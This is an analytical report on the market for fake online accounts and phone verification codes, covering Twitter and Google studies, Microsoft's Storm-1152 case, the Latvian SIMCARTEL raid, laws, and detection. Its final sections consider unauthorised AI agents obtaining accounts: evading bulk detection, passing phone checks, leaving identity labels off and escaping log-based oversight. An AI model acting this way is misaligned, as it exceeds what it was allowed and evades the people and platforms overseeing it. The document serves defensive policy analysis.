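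Prices barely moved during the crackdown, so a price index would not have shown it. But buyers also paid for accounts that were dead on delivery, so at the median price of 4 cents, each working account cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions and about 9 cents two weeks later. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts within 48 hours, so buyers who waited may have paid less.

Thomas and colleagues warned that their detector would lose accuracy once sellers adapted to it. The detector worked so well partly because Twitter applied it to existing accounts, which their makers could no longer change.

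### Google and internet phone numbers

The 2014 paper *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* measured what happened when Google tightened a check, using 4,695 Google accounts bought over ten months. The first batch cost between $85 and $500 per thousand accounts, and Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

During the study, prices at the cheaper end of the market fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers had found a free internet telephone service that gave out a new number for each solved captcha. By combining it with Google's call-forwarding service, they could open up to 25 accounts for the price of one captcha answer. Thomas and colleagues traced 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January to this trick.

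In January, Google blocked the numbers that came from the free service. It also limited other internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices rose back to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the internet carrier that had previously supplied 80%. Sellers had moved to other phone companies, including a few internet services not seen in the earlier purchases.

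The price of accounts fell when sellers found free phone numbers and rose when Google blocked them, which is good evidence that the supply of cheap numbers affects the price. The researchers had no comparison market, so something else could have contributed. Blocking the numbers returned the market to its earlier state but did not end the trade.

Google could not easily have gone further, because blocking an ordinary phone company would have locked out mostly honest people. Only 41% of the accounts registered through the worst internet carrier were legitimate, but 91% to 99% were legitimate at the other heavily abused phone companies.

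The researchers suggested that platforms treat falling prices as an early warning that a defence is failing. This signal worked for Google because the loophole had made new accounts cheaper to produce. It would not have helped measure the effect of the Twitter suspensions, which destroyed accounts sellers had already made.

### Why survival can matter more than price

The cost per surviving account, used earlier to compare platforms, is the price divided by the survival rate. If a phone code costs $0.10 and 5% of the accounts opened with such codes survive, each surviving account costs $2. The table uses invented figures to compare the effects of a more expensive code and better detection.

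| Price of a code | Share of accounts that survive | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 50% | $0.20 |
| $0.20 | 50% | $0.40 |
| $0.10 | 5% | $2 |
| $0.20 | 5% | $4 |
| $0.10 | 1% | $10 |

Doubling the price of a code raises the cost per surviving account as much as halving the survival rate does. But a platform can halve the survival rate several times, and each extra account it catches raises the cost more as the rate approaches zero. Going from 95% survival to 94% raises the cost by about 1%, while going from 5% to 4% raises it by 25%. Raising the cost from 20 cents to $2 through code prices alone would require a tenfold price increase.

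In both studies, enforcement made accounts more expensive. Google's restrictions raised prices at the cheap end of the market by roughly 43% to 67%, enough to reverse an earlier fall of 30% to 40%. Twitter's suspensions raised the cost of a working account about tenfold, but most of that increase had disappeared two weeks later. To sustain the increase, a platform would have had to keep catching new accounts.

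A buyer with a small budget also can't rely on the average. With 5% survival, a buyer needs 20 codes on average to get one surviving account, but there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the first 20 will survive. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes 59 codes, which cost $5.90. These figures hold only if accounts survive or fail independently, which they often don't. If a platform discovers how one seller makes accounts, it can remove all 59 together. Buyers can reduce this risk by spreading orders across sellers, but some sellers resell one another's stock.

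The formula leaves out whatever the buyer has invested in the account. Someone who uses a fake account to deliver a hundred likes loses little when it disappears, but someone who has spent three months using one to build up an online shop or a circle of acquaintances loses that work as well. Late detection can therefore hurt the buyer too, though it is less useful to anyone the account has harmed in the meantime.

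### How platforms find accounts made in bulk

A business that opens thousands of accounts has to automate the work, which makes the accounts similar. The 2013 detector looked for names built to the same formula, skipped steps that real new users take, and forms completed at an inhuman or suspiciously regular speed. Each sign proves little about a single account, but thousands of accounts that share all of them almost certainly have one maker.

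Platforms can also link accounts after they open, for example through a device or payment card that a banned customer used. The experts interviewed by Gurley and Allen stressed that one signal is never enough, because people move house, families share accounts and businesses get new cards. A platform can remove an account soon after it opens if the combined evidence is strong. Otherwise, it may send the account to a human reviewer, and some platforms wait until users complain.

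A platform can catch fake accounts by checking the phone number again later, because the buyer has only borrowed it. Thomas and colleagues found that abusers kept access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month. Asking for a second code some weeks after sign-up would therefore block many fake accounts and inconvenience few honest users. A second email check could work in the same way. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts in the 2013 study came with the password to their email address, so most buyers could not have confirmed the address again.

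These methods catch fewer accounts than they could because platforms hesitate to use them. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said platforms are reluctant to act against new advertisers, since a genuine small business may also start spending as soon as it opens an account. They also described lenient penalties for fraud, with a user who might lose an account after one plainly illegal post keeping it after fifteen fraudulent ones. Between a warning and a ban, a platform can limit how much an account posts, freeze its payments or ask its owner to prove their identity again.

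Mistaken bans are one reason for the hesitation. *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans* (Dent, 2026) covers a case in which Google disabled an account by mistake. The account belonged to an AI developer, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), though Google said the error had nothing to do with AI use. A phone check is kinder to a suspected user than an automatic ban, but an agent could pay a few cents to pass it, at least until the platform asked for a second code.

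### What removal counts leave out

Platforms often publish the number of accounts they remove, but a rise or fall in that number can have several explanations. Meta reported removing 1.4 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The fall could mean that Meta's detection got worse, that fewer people tried to create fake accounts, or that Meta blocked more attempts before they became accounts and so never counted them.

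A removal count also doesn't measure how long the accounts lasted or what they did before they were removed. Deleting a million accounts a minute after they open hurts sellers much more than deleting a million that have already been used for a year. The count also includes only the fakes the platform finds. Meta's estimate that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users were fake is more useful to outsiders, but it too depends on Meta's ability to recognise a fake account.

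Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) describes a narrower operation, in which police helped Meta's investigators find whole networks of scammers. The 3.7 million total is much smaller than the quarterly ones, but removing a connected network may do more damage than removing the same number of unrelated accounts, because the operators also lose their replacement accounts.

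Test purchases avoid most of these problems because the buyer knows how many accounts there were at the start. The NATO researchers' average removal rate of 50.4% covers far fewer accounts than Meta's totals, but it is a better indication of whether a purchase would last.

### Microsoft and Storm-1152

In December 2023, Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in New York against a group it calls Storm-1152. The company said the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. The group also sold captcha answers. Because Microsoft brought a civil case, it could seize the group's websites without waiting for an arrest. Microsoft named three people in Vietnam as the operators.

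Microsoft later reported that sign-up traffic had fallen by about 60% after the seizure, roughly the share of sign-ups it had been identifying as abusive. This is one of the few published before-and-after figures for action against a supplier, and it suggests that one group was behind a very large part of the abusive sign-ups. But Microsoft was measuring the effect of its own action on its own service, and the figure doesn't measure changes in account prices or whether customers went to another email provider.

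After the first seizure, the group set up new infrastructure, and Microsoft returned to court in July 2024 to take it down. A seller that loses its websites loses customers and time, but it still has its people and software.

The case may have affected other platforms. In the 2013 study, 60% of the Twitter accounts were confirmed with Hotmail addresses, and accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. A shortage of Microsoft addresses ought to make many other accounts somewhat more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

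### The SIMCARTEL raid

On 10 October 2025, Latvian police, backed by Europol, raided a business that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* records that police seized 1,200 SIM box devices, 40,000 SIM cards, five servers and two websites. Police also took four luxury cars, €431,000 from bank accounts and €266,000 in cryptocurrency. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests across the wider operation.

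Investigators estimate that customers used the service to create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. The 40,000 seized cards would have produced only 6.4 million accounts if each had opened one account on each of 160 services, so the business must have gone through several hundred thousand cards or used the same numbers repeatedly. The police seized what the farm held that day, and a seller with access to new cards could replace it.

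Known fraud losses are small relative to the number of accounts created. About 3,200 victims in Latvia and Austria lost nearly €5 million, or roughly 10 cents per account. Many of the accounts probably served other purposes, such as fake engagement or ordinary privacy, and there may be many uncounted victims elsewhere. SecurityWeek quotes Europol's warning that the true scale of the network was still emerging.

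Latvian police opened the case under provisions on money laundering, on data that enables the illegal use of payment tools, and on altering or distributing the data that identifies devices on a phone network. The suspects had presented their business as legitimate, and selling a phone code was not itself one of the listed offences. A prosecutor in a similar case may therefore need to connect the seller to fraud or to forbidden equipment, which takes longer than showing that the seller broke a platform's rules.

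No published study shows what the raid did to prices. The data in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* end in July 2025, less than three months before the raid. The Cambridge index has kept recording prices since then, so researchers could still compare price changes in countries where the Latvian business supplied many phone numbers with those in countries where it supplied few. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether the raid or something else caused a price rise in late 2025.

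Two months after the raid, one of the largest code sellers disappeared. *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a post on a blog that appears to belong to a competitor, describes a site with more than 200,000 monthly users that closed in December 2025 without notice or refunds. A competitor has an interest in telling that story, and the reason for the closure is not established and may have had nothing to do with enforcement. Whatever the cause, customers who had paid in advance lost their money.

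The police had removed a big supplier, but buyers could still find others. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) found Russian and Chinese companies offering temporary British numbers in September 2026, almost a year after the raid.

### Laws against SIM farms and fake followers

Britain's law makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason, and a court in England or Wales can impose an unlimited fine. According to the University of Cambridge, the law had not yet taken effect in December 2025. The average price of a British code was 10 cents in the year to July 2025, so that figure can serve as a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

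The Latvian case is a reason to expect only a modest effect from the British ban on SIM farm equipment. A farm in Riga could hold SIM cards from dozens of countries, and the ban does not cover a British SIM card plugged in abroad. Rules on who may buy a SIM card still limit supply when the card is used in another country, which may partly explain why verification codes cost more in Japan and Australia.

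Russia's ban on registering accounts for third parties had a clearer effect. By September 2025 sellers had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers, which had been among the cheapest. The sellers, some of them in Russia, kept selling numbers from other countries. A government can evidently remove its own country's numbers from the open market if sellers take the threat seriously. This helps on apps such as WhatsApp, where a buyer may need a local number, but does little on Facebook.

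The American rule on fake followers targets engagement, not phone numbers. The FTC adopted it under its general power to define unfair and deceptive trade practices, and it took effect in October 2024. It lets the agency ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019, the FTC had already settled for $2.5 million with Devumi, which had sold fake followers to actors, athletes and others. Most of that amount was suspended because the owner could not pay.

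No one has measured the rule's effect on prices or sales. The NATO researchers easily bought fake engagement from ten sellers a year after it took effect, but they were buying in Europe, and the biggest seller whose payments they could trace was probably Russian. The rule is more likely to influence American companies that buy followers, because they have an address and assets that the FTC can reach. An unauthorised agent has neither, and its operator might not know about the purchase, which matters because the rule depends partly on what the buyer knew.

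### How much of this applies to AI agents

The detectors in these studies caught sellers because the sellers made thousands of accounts in the same way. An AI agent that opens three accounts, picks ordinary names and reads the welcome page leaves no such pattern. The 2013 study suggests that so few accounts may be hard to detect. Its detector missed the 5% of purchased accounts that did not form a large enough group with others, and the researchers ignored groups of fewer than ten.

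An agent that bought from a gray market would lose that advantage. It would receive an account that a seller had made in bulk, with a registration record that showed the seller's habits, and could lose it in a purge aimed at the seller's other customers. Some sellers would also steal from the agent. In the 2013 study, the seller or somebody else logged in to 10% of the purchased accounts after the sale. For an agent that needs only a few accounts, opening its own may be safer as well as cheaper, if it can get past the phone check.

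Copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to solve problems in similar ways, which could help a platform link their accounts. Anthropic identified the distillation accounts partly by their similar prompts and timing. Agents can vary their wording more easily than a script can, but it is unknown whether they would vary their habits enough to avoid being linked. That probably depends on whether they know what the platform is looking for.

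Money limits an agent less than the studies of spammers might suggest. A spammer needs thousands of accounts and earns very little from each, so raising the cost of an account from 9 cents to $2 could ruin the business. The agent with $32 a week to spare could still buy 16 accounts a week at $2. If it registered accounts itself using 10-cent codes, a platform would have to catch all but about three in a thousand before one usable account used up the agent's weekly surplus. Long before that, the agent would have made hundreds of failed registrations, perhaps from one rented server, and these are easy to notice.

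Agents also leave records that human criminals do not. Anthropic's search of its transcripts shows that a company can look for misconduct months after it happens. Thomas and his colleagues had to infer how sellers worked from the accounts the sellers produced, but an investigator with an agent's logs could read which sellers it had tried and which accounts it still held, then close those accounts together. This would not work for an agent running an openly available model on its own rented machine, where nobody else keeps the logs.

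Speed could help either side. Sellers took about two weeks to get working Twitter accounts back on sale, while an agent could change its approach within minutes of a rejection. But automatic defences are also fast. PyPI, for example, removed the malicious package within about an hour.

### Labels for agents and proof of personhood

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes monitoring agents, logging their activity, and giving them identifiers that would let websites recognize them and could show who is responsible for them. In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began using a simple version of such an identifier, a cryptographic signature on its web requests that lets a site confirm where they came from.

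An agent acting without permission has good reason to leave the label off, but labels could still help indirectly. If most legitimate agents carry one, websites can admit them on known terms and treat unlabelled visitors that behave like software with more suspicion. A label would also give a platform someone to contact when an authorised agent starts doing something its operator never approved. The incidents of summer 2026 fit that description better than they fit that of a runaway agent.

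Proof of personhood instead asks people to show that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then gives them one digital credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a person without giving a name. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so two sites can't track the holder by comparing records. But a single site can recognise a credential that has been used there before, and can limit its holder to, say, three accounts.

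A limit of three accounts per person on each platform would be hard on bulk sellers. If the Latvian service's 50 million accounts were spread evenly over 160 platforms, each platform would have about 312,500. The seller would have needed the credentials of more than 100,000 people, rather than just phone cards. An agent looking for one account would need only one willing person. Audricus Phagnasay let strangers use his name with an employer for $3,450, and lending an anonymous credential would probably seem much less risky.

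The privacy objections are serious, even though the design hides the holder's name from websites. The issuer still has to check that each applicant is unique, using an identity document or a biometric measurement. World, a company that scans people's irises for this purpose, has had trouble with several governments, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics or press an issuer to record more than it promised. People without documents could lose access to everyday services.

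Widespread use would also weaken online anonymity. A whistleblower who can open a fresh account today might have to use a credential that the issuer can revoke, and a site that has banned someone could keep them out permanently, even if the ban was unfair. Limiting the requirement to activities where numbers matter, such as voting in polls or reviewing products, would avoid some of this but leave ordinary accounts about as easy to buy as they are now.
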